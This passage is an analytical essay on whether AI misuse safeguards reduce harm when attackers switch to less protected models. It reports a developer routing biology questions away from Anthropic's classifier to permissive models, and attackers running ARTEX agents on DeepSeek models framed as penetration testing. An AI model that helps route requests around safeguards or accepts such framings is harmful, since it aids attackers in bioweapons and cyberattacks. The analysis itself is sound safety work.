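Safeguards can reduce the recorded misuse of a developer's model without preventing much harm. Suppose 100 attackers a year use model A, which raises each one's chance of success from 2% to 10%, so that on average ten attacks succeed each year. The developer then adds perfect safeguards, and all 100 attackers switch to an unprotected model B. If B is as useful as A, ten attacks a year still succeed, although none of them involve A. If B gives each attacker only an 8% chance, eight succeed. The number falls to two only if B has good safeguards as well.

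Something like this has happened in both domains. After Anthropic's classifier blocked the chikungunya requests, the platform's developer routed biology questions to more permissive models and wrote a test that failed if a question Claude would refuse still reached Claude. In cybersecurity, The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* quotes the FBI's finding that attackers mostly ran ARTEX on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributed this to the models' capabilities, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". Since price and ability also mattered, some attackers would probably have chosen DeepSeek even if every model had the same safeguards.

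Attackers' choice of less protected models is some evidence that safeguards work, because people wouldn't bother to avoid a safeguard that didn't hinder them. Switching models can also reduce harm when the model they switch to is weaker. Anthropic thinks the bird flu researcher got substantially less help from Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 than its more capable models would have given. But the ARTEX attacks show that a cheap model can be good enough to do serious damage, and then safeguards on the best models mainly change which developer's product the attackers use.

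Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse that Anthropic described in September involved its Fable or Mythos models. This is weak evidence that the models are less dangerous than Anthropic claims. They had been available for only a short part of the period, they had stronger safeguards, and attackers could get adequate help elsewhere. Each of these would have kept the record clean even if the models were extremely capable.
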